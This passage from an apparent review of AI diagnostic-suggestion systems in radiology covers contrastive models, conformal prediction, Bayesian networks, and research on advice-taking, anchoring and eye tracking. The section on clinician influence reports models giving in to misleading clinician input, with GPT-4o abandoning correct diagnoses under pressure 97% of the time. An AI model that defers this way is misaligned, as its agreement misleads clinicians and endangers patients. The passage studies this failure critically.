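Image-text contrastive models don't write anything. They measure how well a piece of text matches an image, and they learn to do this from large collections of scans with their reports. One part of the model turns the image into a list of numbers and another part does the same for the text. Training is contrastive, with the image's own report as the match and the other reports in the batch as the negatives:

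image-to-text loss = −log( e^(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s(i,j)/τ) )

Here s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between image i and report j, τ is the temperature, and the sum covers every report in the batch. A corresponding text-to-image loss compares each report with every image, and training combines the two losses. The formula has the same form as BRAINSTORM's similarity loss, but it links images to texts and gives no extra weight to hard negatives.

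Once the model is trained, the user can give it any list of disease names. The model scores each name by its similarity to the image and sorts the names by score. It can easily rank hundreds of diagnoses, including ones for which nobody has labeled any images. The scores are not probabilities. Software can convert them into percentages that add up to 100, but those percentages change whenever someone adds a disease to the list. CheXzero, a contrastive model for chest X-rays, avoids this by comparing the image with a pair of phrases for each disease, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

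Contrastive models are weakest on small details. The standard method compares a summary of the whole image with a summary of the whole report, but in radiology a slight difference in appearance can mean a different disease (Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*). The loss also treats every other report in the batch as a mismatch, even one for a patient with the same disease.

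Quigley and colleagues trained a model, RadTex, to write the report from the image instead, and it outperformed CheXzero on three of four classification tasks. RadTex can also complete a sentence that begins with a chosen word. The researchers used this to get more specific reports, but a system could also use it to raise an alternative, by starting a sentence with a disease that the reader left out and letting the model finish it from the image.

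### Retrieving similar cases

A system can also use these lists of numbers to search an archive of past scans. It converts the new scan into a list and finds the scans whose lists are most similar. To produce alternatives, it can skip cases that share the leading diagnosis and show the nearest case for each of several other diagnoses. The reader then sees actual images with known outcomes, which are easier to check against the new scan than a disease name alone.

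But two scans may be close because they came from the same machine or show patients of similar build, rather than because the diseases look alike. Rare diseases are also harder to find this way. If an archive holds 900 cases of bacterial pneumonia and 5 of tuberculosis, some of the pneumonias will probably resemble almost any new chest X-ray more closely than the few tuberculosis cases do. Searching separately for the nearest case of each disease would help, but five examples cannot show every way tuberculosis can look. And unless a pathologist or a later test has confirmed the old diagnoses, any errors in them will carry over into the system's suggestions.

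A system can retrieve reference articles instead of cases. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches the website Radiopaedia for evidence supporting and contradicting each answer option of a multiple-choice question. An LLM then answers the question with this evidence in its prompt. Across 25 LLMs and 104 text-only questions, average accuracy rose from 67% to 75%.

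A radiologist judged the retrieved material fully relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions. Accuracy on those rose from 68% to 81%, which implies a gain of about four points on the other 56. The largest models improved little, presumably because they had already learned most of what the articles contain. Listing the evidence for and against each candidate would suit a radiologist well, but the candidates in this experiment came from the questions, and a working system would have to generate them first.

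### Weighing the signs with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network stores how common each disease is and how often each sign occurs in it. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each disease is, given the signs. In the simplest version, which treats the signs as independent of one another within each disease, the calculation is:

P(disease | signs) ∝ P(disease) × P(sign 1 | disease) × P(sign 2 | disease) × …

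Andreas Rauschecker, Jeffrey Rudie and colleagues built such networks for brain MRI. Image-analysis software outlines the lesion and measures features such as its brightness, size and location, and the network combines these features with information about the patient. In other designs, a radiologist enters the features by hand.

Suppose a brain mass has a bright rim on a contrast scan, and the question is whether its center shows restricted diffusion, which is typical of an abscess. The percentages in this table are invented.

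| Disease | Before checking | How often the disease shows the sign | If the sign is present | If the sign is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade glioma | 60% | 10% | 33% | 66% |
| Metastasis | 30% | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Abscess | 10% | 90% | 50% | 1% |

Anyone can follow how the network reached its answer. The network can also calculate which sign would change the ranking most, which shows the reader what to check again. This is close to the second sense of "less likely" in Tang and colleagues' work, a diagnosis that would become possible if one detail were different.

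If the radiologist or the software wrongly records the sign as absent, the probability of an abscess in the table falls from 10% to 1%, and the diagnosis drops off any short list. The network is limited to the diseases and signs that its builders included, and for rare diseases they may have to rely on experts' guesses for the probabilities.

### Letting uncertainty set the length of the list

Most systems show a fixed number of diagnoses. Conformal prediction instead adjusts the length of the list for each patient, so that the list contains the right diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. It relies on a separate model to make the diagnoses, and works with any model that gives each disease a probability.

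*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the standard procedure. It starts with n patients whose diagnoses are known and whose scans played no part in training the model. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct diagnosis, so a high score means that the model did badly. If α is the acceptable share of lists without the right diagnosis, the threshold q̂ is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores run from lowest to highest (the brackets mean rounding up). For a new patient, the rule is:

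list = every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q̂

With 99 patients and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.88, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.12.

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade glioma | 0.46 | Yes |
| Metastasis | 0.27 | Yes |
| Lymphoma | 0.14 | Yes |
| Abscess | 0.09 | No |
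| Demyelinating lesion | 0.04 | No |

For another patient, the model might give glioma 0.95, and the list would contain only glioma. If the hospital wanted the right diagnosis on 95% of lists, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score. That might be 0.93, which would lower the cutoff to 0.07 and add the abscess to the earlier patient's list.

The rule works because a new patient's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 lowest. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the lists become longer. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) found that more accurate models tend to produce shorter lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that well-designed conformal lists are shorter on average than fixed-length lists that contain the right answer equally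 often.

The guarantee holds on average across all patients, so it may not hold for those with rare diseases. Suppose 95% of patients have common diseases, and their lists include the correct diagnosis 94% of the time. The lists for the other 5%, who have rare diseases, could include it only 14% of the time and the overall figure would still be 90%. The system would then be of little use to the patients who most need an alternative.

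*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a popular version of the method met its overall target on a set of organ images but listed more than one answer for only 10 of 17,778 images. Six of those ten lists included the right answer. Ten lists are too few to give a reliable rate, but a system that offers an alternative for only about one in 1,800 images can hardly correct many errors.

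The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble the earlier ones, which may not be true at another hospital or with a new scanner. It is also an average over all the sets of patients that could have been used to set the threshold, whereas a hospital would probably set it once and keep it. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue. When they set the threshold with only 10 images, 19% of the resulting systems included the right answer less than 85% of the time, against a target of 90%. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

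*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) has a better measure for judging alternatives, the "rescue rate". This is the share of cases with a wrong first choice in which the list still contains the right diagnosis. If a model's first choice is right for 70 of 100 patients, and its list always includes that choice and contains the right diagnosis for 90, then the list corrects 20 of the 30 errors, a rescue rate of 67%.

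### Most likely, most overlooked or most dangerous

All of these designs normally rank diagnoses by how well they fit the evidence. A system meant to correct errors could instead put first the diagnoses the reader has overlooked, or those that would cause the most harm if missed.

The three rankings can differ a lot. Suppose the radiologist's draft mentions a glioma and a metastasis, and a panel of doctors has scored the harm of missing each disease from 1 to 10. These scores are also invented.

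| Diagnosis | Model's probability | In the draft? | Harm if missed | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade glioma | 0.46 | Yes | 3 | 1.38 |
| Metastasis | 0.27 | Yes | 3 | 0.81 |
| Lymphoma | 0.14 | No | 4 | 0.56 |
| Abscess | 0.09 | No | 10 | 0.90 |
| Demyelinating lesion | 0.04 | No | 2 | 0.08 |

This radiologist would learn nothing new from a list of the two most probable diseases. Of the three diseases missing from the draft, lymphoma is the most probable, but the abscess has the highest expected harm. The abscess is therefore probably the most useful one to mention, even though it is not on the conformal list.

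To rank diagnoses by danger, someone must decide how harmful each error would be, because a system can't learn that from images alone. If the harm scores are too high, the system will suggest dangerous diagnoses even when they are very unlikely, such as a brain abscess for an ordinary headache. Ranking diagnoses by what the radiologist has overlooked requires information about that radiologist. BRAINSTORM is designed to work without this information by suggesting diagnoses that radiologists in general would find less obvious. The alternative is to give the system the radiologist's draft, but the draft can bias the system.

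### When the system depends on the reader

Written findings omit whatever the reader missed. An LLM given only the original findings in Busby and colleagues' case of a feverish 17-year-old might have listed tuberculosis as a general possibility, but it could not have used the eroded ribs to rank tuberculosis higher, because the findings did not mention them.

The wording can also mislead. A radiologist who has already decided on pneumonia may write "consolidation", which suggests pneumonia, where a colleague would write "mass". An LLM given "consolidation" will probably produce the same diagnosis, and this will look like independent support.

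The influence is more direct if the system also receives the reader's diagnosis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this influence with 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which described imaging results in writing but included no images. The researchers tested 21 variants of eight models. The variants differed mainly in the amount of reasoning before the answer. Each variant produced a list of three to seven diagnoses under three conditions, 20 times per case.

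In one condition, the model received the case alone. In another, it also received an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and suitable next steps. In a third, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The researchers always told the model to do its own analysis and not to copy the clinician.

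After the misleading input, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants. After the expert input, they listed it 20.4 points more often, and all 21 improved. The expert had supplied the answer, so some of this improvement probably came from copying it, and the researchers could not tell how much.

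The averages don't show how widely the models differed. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points after misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning but 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher settings, and Qwen3 lost 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. The amount of reasoning made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost 1.6 to 4.9 points.

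Admitting doubt in the clinician's input also helped. The researchers tested this on three models by adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the right diagnosis in 70.5% of runs on its own, 67.3% after misleading input, and 73.0% when the misleading input included the statement of doubt. GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash also recovered what they had lost, and all three kept the benefit of expert input. After misleading input, the statement also helped Claude put the right diagnosis first more often, but it made little or no difference to how often the other two did so.

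Such a sentence would be easy to add to every prompt. But a system that waits for the reader to express doubt would miss the cases that matter most here, because a radiologist who has settled on a diagnosis too early does not feel unsure.

Lopez and colleagues also tested whether the models would change their diagnoses when a clinician argued for a different one. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, but it also switched from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97.0% of the time, so its agreement is worthless as a check. GPT-5 changed its answers less often when it used more reasoning. It kept 93.8% of its right answers under pressure, up from 54.3%, but corrected only 26.3% of its wrong ones, down from 86.4%. In a system meant to offer a second opinion, changing answers too rarely is probably a lesser fault than changing them too easily, since the radiologist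 makes the final decision.

Another safeguard is to keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of 20 runs. The researchers found that this removed most of the harmful next steps that models copied from the clinician. For steps rated as potentially fatal, the share copied fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, while 73.1% of the helpful steps were kept. Applied to a list of diagnoses, the same filter would tend to delete the unusual ones, which may appear in only a few runs.

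The misleading clinicians in the main experiment were constructed, and the cases were harder than most. But the shift toward the clinician's diagnoses also appeared with notes from real doctors. In that test, the share of GPT-4o's lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the doctor's list rose from 8.3% to 79.4% after the model received the doctor's list.

This matters because a second opinion is only useful when it differs from the first. Suppose a radiologist misdiagnoses 10% of patients and a system misdiagnoses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the system is right for 80% of the patients the radiologist misdiagnoses, or 8% of all patients. If the system is given the radiologist's draft and repeats three-quarters of the errors in it, that figure falls to 2.5%. A system that works only from the images doesn't start from the radiologist's mistake, though it still isn't fully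 independent, because some scans are hard for everyone and many models were trained on radiologists' reports.

For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list before entering any human reasoning. The system can still rank diagnoses by what the radiologist has overlooked. The model can produce its list from the images and the clinical history, and a simple comparison can then remove the diagnoses already in the radiologist's draft, without giving the model the draft.

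## How a named diagnosis changes the reader's judgement

A suggested diagnosis can help a reader by bringing up a disease they hadn't considered. It can also count as evidence for that disease, because a good system names a disease more often when the patient has it. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much the suggestion should count, then compare that with what readers actually do.

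### How far a suggestion should move a careful reader

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 5% chance that a brain mass is an abscess, and a system then lists an abscess among its suggestions. In this invented example, the system lists the disease for 90% of the patients who have it and 30% of those who don't. The suggestion is therefore three times as common in patients with an abscess, and this ratio is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule applies it to the odds:

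odds after the suggestion = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying by 3 gives 15 to 95, or a 13.6% chance. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 50 have an abscess, and the system suggests abscess for 45 of them. It also suggests abscess for 285 of the 950 without one, so 45 of the 330 patients with this suggestion, or 13.6%, have an abscess.

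A careful reader would take the abscess more seriously than before but still consider it unlikely. A list without the abscess would be stronger evidence than a list with it, because the system omits abscess for only 10% of the patients who have one and for 70% of those who don't. Its omission would lower the chance of an abscess from 5% to 0.7%.

Systems that name a disease too readily provide weaker evidence. MedGemma reported atelectasis so often in patients without it that its likelihood ratio for the condition was only 1.4, which would raise a 5% probability to 6.8%. A program like BRAINSTORM, which is designed to suggest diagnoses that readers would overlook, may have a ratio close to 1, in which case its suggestions should hardly change the probability. They can still remind readers to consider a diagnosis, but the evidence has to come from another look at the images.

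The reader also has to allow for overlap between what they have seen and what the system detects. Suppose the radiologist has already noticed a bright rim around the mass, and the system reacts to the same rim. Among patients with such a rim, it might list an abscess for 95% of those who have an abscess and 80% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.2, and the 5% chance rises to 5.9%. This second ratio is the right one to use, but a radiologist is unlikely to know it.

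### How far advice moves people

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reader puts the chance of cancer at 20%, sees a system's estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

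The average weight people give to advice in such experiments is typically about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. That is often too low. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) explain that a weight of 0.5 gives the most accurate results when the adviser is drawn at random from the same population as the person judging. But most of the earlier experiments used students and unimportant questions. When Pálfi and colleagues showed British family doctors a real cancer risk calculator's estimates, the doctors on average gave the calculator and their own judgment equal weight.

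Doctors may prefer a computer's advice to a colleague's. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, 283 clinicians estimated patients' chances of surviving two weeks and then received advice. The advice was the same for everyone, but clinicians gave it 0.12 more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician.

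People can learn how much weight an adviser deserves. Pálfi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the correct answer after each question. They gave a poor adviser's advice a weight of 0.26 and a good adviser's 0.52. A radiologist who rarely finds out the final diagnosis can't learn this way.

An average weight of 0.3 may also come from very different habits. Every reader might move 30% of the way toward the advice, or three in ten might copy it while the other seven ignore it. The second pattern would be more worrying in a hospital, because those who copy would repeat all of the system's errors and the rest would get no help. The formula also requires numerical estimates, but most diagnostic systems only list names. Unless researchers ask readers to rate each disease's probability, they can only count how often the diagnosis changes.

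### Why naming an alternative could help

The best-known argument that these suggestions help comes from a technique called considering the opposite. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite possibility and gave others materials that made it more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased.

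The materials that raised the other possibility without telling anyone how to think are the closer parallel to a diagnosis on a screen. But the technique depends on people thinking about the alternative. Participants in Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) had to write down reasons for and against each possible answer, which is much more than a radiologist does by reading the word "abscess" and moving on.

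Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, tested whether a list of possible diagnoses is enough to change a doctor's judgement. Three earlier studies had found that family doctors diagnosed more accurately when given such a list at the start of a consultation. The researchers suspected that the list made doctors less sure of their first idea, and so more willing to change it.

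In the first experiment, 194 family doctors each diagnosed two patients described in writing. They gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one of the two patients, they then had to spend at least ten seconds on a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses. Finally, they received further, somewhat ambiguous information about the patient and could change their minds.

The doctors' certainty in their first diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it. They changed their diagnosis in 50.0% of cases with the list and 46.9% without. Both differences were in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant. Two further experiments also showed no clear and consistent effect of the suggestions on the doctors' reasoning.

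The doctors' initial confidence had a much stronger effect. Confident doctors looked for less information, interpreted it with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often. Kourtidis and colleagues also suggest that a list might make this worse, because doctors who see their own diagnosis on it may take that as confirmation. This is a particular risk with lists of the most likely diseases, which will usually include the reader's first diagnosis.

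These results are compatible with the earlier gains in accuracy, because the lists may have helped as reminders without making anyone more open-minded. The doctors in this experiment also saw the list at a different point, after they had committed to a diagnosis. However, a radiologist who settles on an answer too early is in the same position.

### Why named diseases seem more likely

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) predicts that a disease will seem more probable simply because someone has named it. The theory assumes that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of "support", roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind:

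judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for the alternatives)

Suppose a glioma has a support of 6 and "something else" has a support of 2. The glioma then seems 75% likely. If "something else" becomes "lymphoma, abscess or a demyelinating lesion", with supports of 2, 2 and 1, the glioma seems only 6/11, or 55%, likely, even though nothing about the patient has changed. Tversky and Koehler called replacing a general category with specific examples "unpacking".

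Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues demonstrated the effect in doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half divided a total probability of 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others used a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

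The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average. Those with the long list, which named three more of the diseases covered by that option, gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. Naming the three diseases also cut the probability given to gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

Lowering confidence could help a radiologist who is too sure of a glioma, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking for this purpose. But the effect occurs whether or not the named diseases deserve more attention. In another experiment, they described a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack to 52 experienced doctors, showed each doctor only one of four possible outcomes, and asked how likely it was.

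| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The four outcomes cover every possibility, so the estimates should add up to 100%. On average, each group overestimated the likelihood of the outcome it was given, compared with the published frequency. A system that shows a single alternative may have the same effect, because the reader thinks about the named disease and not the others.

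Mentioning more diagnoses also influenced decisions. The researchers told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a CT scan of the head. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. The woman was taking steroids, which make infections more likely, so the extra scans may have been justified. The same effect in a patient at low risk would lead to unnecessary tests.

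### When the list is incomplete or too long

If naming a disease makes it seem more likely, leaving it off the list should make it seem less likely. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a problem into branches. Their main example was a car that won't start. Some participants saw a tree without several major branches. They should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

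A list of five diagnoses may look complete to a radiologist even when the right one is missing, and the radiologist may then be less likely to think of it than if there had been no list. A diagnosis's absence from the list can be evidence against it, as in the abscess example, but only if the system could have suggested it. Radiologists usually can't tell from the screen whether the system judged a disease unlikely or never learned to recognize it.

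Making the list longer reduces this problem but creates others. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. Thinking of a few made the actual outcome feel less inevitable, but having to think of ten made it feel more so. The researchers' explanation is that people found it hard to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives. A system that supplies the diagnoses avoids this difficulty, but the difficulty could return if the reader had to argue for each diagnosis.

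Very weak alternatives can make the leading possibility seem more likely, even when someone else supplies them. *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* (Windschitl and Chambers, 2004) reports six experiments in which this often happened. In one example, people imagined holding 39 raffle tickets when one other person held 31. They felt more confident of winning when two more people joined with 2 and 3 tickets, although their real chance had dropped from 56% to 52%. The effect disappeared when the newcomers held 4 and 8 tickets.

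Adding weak alternatives can make a strong candidate seem more likely, which Windschitl and Chambers attribute to the contrast between them. *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Memory* points out that added alternatives should lower the leading candidate's probability or leave it unchanged. In the experiments reported in Windschitl and Young's *The Influence of Alternative Outcomes on Gut-Level Perceptions of Certainty* (2001), people's certainty about one outcome also depended on how the evidence was spread over the others. A radiologist might therefore feel surer of a glioma with a 40% probability if six other diseases share the remaining 60% fairly evenly than if one of the six has 35%.

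A far-fetched suggestion might make a radiologist more confident in a wrong first impression, as well as waste their time. This is a reason to prefer the medium matches that Tang and colleagues wanted, which are plausible but not obvious. However, the experiments involved trivia and games of chance. The effect appeared in bets and verbal ratings but not in numerical probabilities, but radiologists mostly express likelihood in words. Time pressure made the effect larger, which is another reason to take it seriously in a busy department.

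### Pathologists who moved toward the computer

The theories predict both benefit and harm, so experiments with specialists are needed to measure the size of each. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring on AI output in 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

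The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often substantially wrong on the rest. It reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum proportion of tumor cells for a common genetic test. In 38 (7%) of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. Only 29 changes were helpful. The AI therefore improved the estimates on average, but these changes slightly increased the number of wrong decisions. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the risk is higher when a correct expert gets wrong advice.

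In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. For example, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was better than the expert's and 0.30 when it was worse, so the experts could apparently recognize some of the bad advice but were still influenced by it.

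These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without it. People rarely give the same estimate twice. The AI and the experts were also estimating the same true percentage, so a second unaided estimate would often have been closer to the AI's by coincidence. For the same reason, some of the 38 harmful changes might have happened anyway.

Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful changes were equally common with and without time pressure (19 in each condition), but their average error rose from 19 percentage points without it to 28 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt more confident when working alone. The screen also showed explanations of the AI's estimate, which may have increased trust in it.

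### Radiologists who gave the computer too little weight

The largest experiment on radiologists found nearly the opposite problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. Both the system and the radiologists gave a probability for each possible abnormality, and the researchers compared these with the average opinion of five chest radiology specialists.

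The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own, but did not make them more accurate on average. To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal user of Bayes' rule. In simplified form, their model is:

log odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

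An ideal reader would count only what the AI's evidence adds to their own, and would give full weight to both (b = 1 for the AI's evidence and d = 1 for their own). In the model that best fit the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. They gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

The researchers found that radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The first error alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made their judgements worse, because a reader who adjusts too little in the right direction still improves.

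Suppose an abnormality is present in 5% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance of the abnormality, and the AI also gives 30% because of the same shadow. The radiologist should stay at 30%, because the AI has added no new information. A reader who treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence would go up to 78%, because 30% is much higher than 5%. With the weights that the researchers estimated, the radiologist would go up to 45%, which is still too high even though the AI gets only about a quarter of the proper weight.

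The AI's predictions helped radiologists when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made them less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but made those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there less accurate.

The model also shows how much more the AI could have reduced the radiologists' errors if they had used it well. In cases where the model predicted that the AI would help, their average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an ideal reader's would have fallen by 0.208. Where the model predicted harm, their average error rose by 0.042, while an ideal reader's would have fallen by 0.085.

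### When readers rely too much and too little

The pathologists' weight of 0.44 and the radiologists' weight of 0.26 are not directly comparable, because the first is for averaging percentages and the second is for combining evidence. The tasks also differed. People are poor at estimating proportions by eye, so the pathologists may have had good reason to rely on a computer that counts cells.

Both results would make sense if readers respond to most advice by moving part of the way toward it. They would then move too little when the advice is strong and new, and too much when it is wrong or repeats what they have already seen, so the same reader can make both errors. A list of diagnoses is probably most harmful when the suggestion is vague and the reader was right to be confident.

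Some readers also benefit more from AI than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from the same 227 radiologists, using 15 types of abnormality and scoring each answer as right or wrong. Accuracy rose only from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. Less accurate radiologists improved more, as expected, because they had more errors to correct. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also improved more. This fits the idea that using advice well depends on knowing when one's own judgment is unreliable, although the data show only a correlation.

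Radiologists' reliance on a system can also change as they gain experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected about half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all of them. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Either could explain the fall in rejections.

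## How a suggestion changes where the reader looks

Eye tracking records where a reader looks and for how long, so it can help show whether radiologists who accept more of a system's flags are checking the images less carefully. Researchers have used it to study systems that mark suspicious spots on an image. Nobody appears to have published an eye-tracking study of systems that suggest diagnoses, so the experiments with marks are the best available guide to how a suggested diagnosis affects the way radiologists search an image.

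### How radiologists search an image

*A time slice analysis of dentistry students' visual search strategies* describes a model of how experienced radiologists search an image, which Nodine and Kundel based on experts looking for lung nodules, small round spots on a chest X-ray. The expert first takes in the whole image at a glance rather than scanning it line by line, then looks briefly at suspicious areas across much of it, then looks longer at possible abnormalities, and finally goes back to them to decide. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that the first eye-position study in medical imaging, in 1963, found that search patterns differed between readers and covered the image unevenly.

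In a typical eye tracker, according to the radiological society RSNA, two infrared lights in front of the screen illuminate the reader's eyes, and a camera records the reflections, which show where on the screen the reader is looking. A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot. Dwell time is the total time the gaze stays on a region, such as a tumor. Coverage is the share of the image that the reader looked at.

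Coverage depends on how much a person can take in around each fixation, which is called the useful field of view. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung studies, gives this as 5° for chest X-rays and 2.7° for CT. At a distance of 60 cm, one degree is about 1 cm on the screen. The review also found that higher coverage was strongly associated with correct detection.

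Radiologists often miss lesions they have looked at. *Spatial and time domain analysis of eye-tracking data during screening* reports that Kundel and colleagues classified 30% of missed lung cancers as search errors, in which the eyes never reached the lesion, 25% as recognition errors and 45% as decision errors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* says researchers traditionally consider the three types about equally common. By either estimate, readers look at most of the lesions they miss, and directing their eyes to a new place can correct only the search errors.

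### Missing the second abnormality

Radiologists who find one abnormality are more likely to miss another, an effect called satisfaction of search. In premature closure, a similar error, the reader overlooks a second explanation for the same abnormality. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues demonstrated satisfaction of search in 1990 by adding artificial nodules to chest X-rays that already showed other abnormalities. Readers then detected fewer of the original abnormalities.

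Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes miss another, an error called satisfaction of search. Despite the name, when Berbaum's group tracked readers' eyes, they found that in most of these errors the reader had looked at the missed abnormality. Finding the first one seems to change how readers judge what they see afterwards.

Radiologists who expect a particular abnormality can miss something else. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in chest CT scans, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last one. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice the gorilla, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twelve of those 20 had looked straight at it.

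### What a disease name could do

A suggested diagnosis gives the reader something new to expect. Many diseases have typical sites and accompanying findings, so a reader who knows them can use the diagnosis to decide where to look. In the case of the feverish 17-year-old whose tuberculosis was mistaken for pneumonia, a suggestion of tuberculosis might have led the radiologist to check the tops of the lungs, the lymph nodes and perhaps the eroded ribs. It could also have drawn attention away from findings unrelated to tuberculosis, especially if the radiologist was in a hurry.

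There is some evidence that radiologists search differently for different diseases. In *Seeing through experts' eyes* (2026), five radiologists each read the same 41 chest X-rays. Within a disease category, the radiologists spread their gaze over the image in similar ways to one another. Waite and colleagues describe a study that compared eye movements longer and shorter than 1.6° and found that people view diffuse lung disease differently from disease in one spot. Medical students changed their viewing pattern in the same way as senior radiologists, but were much worse at choosing the likely diagnosis.

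The disease was visible in the images used in these studies, so they don't show that its name alone would change where a reader looks. The students' results also suggest that a reader can look in the right way without knowing what the abnormality means.

### What marks on an image do

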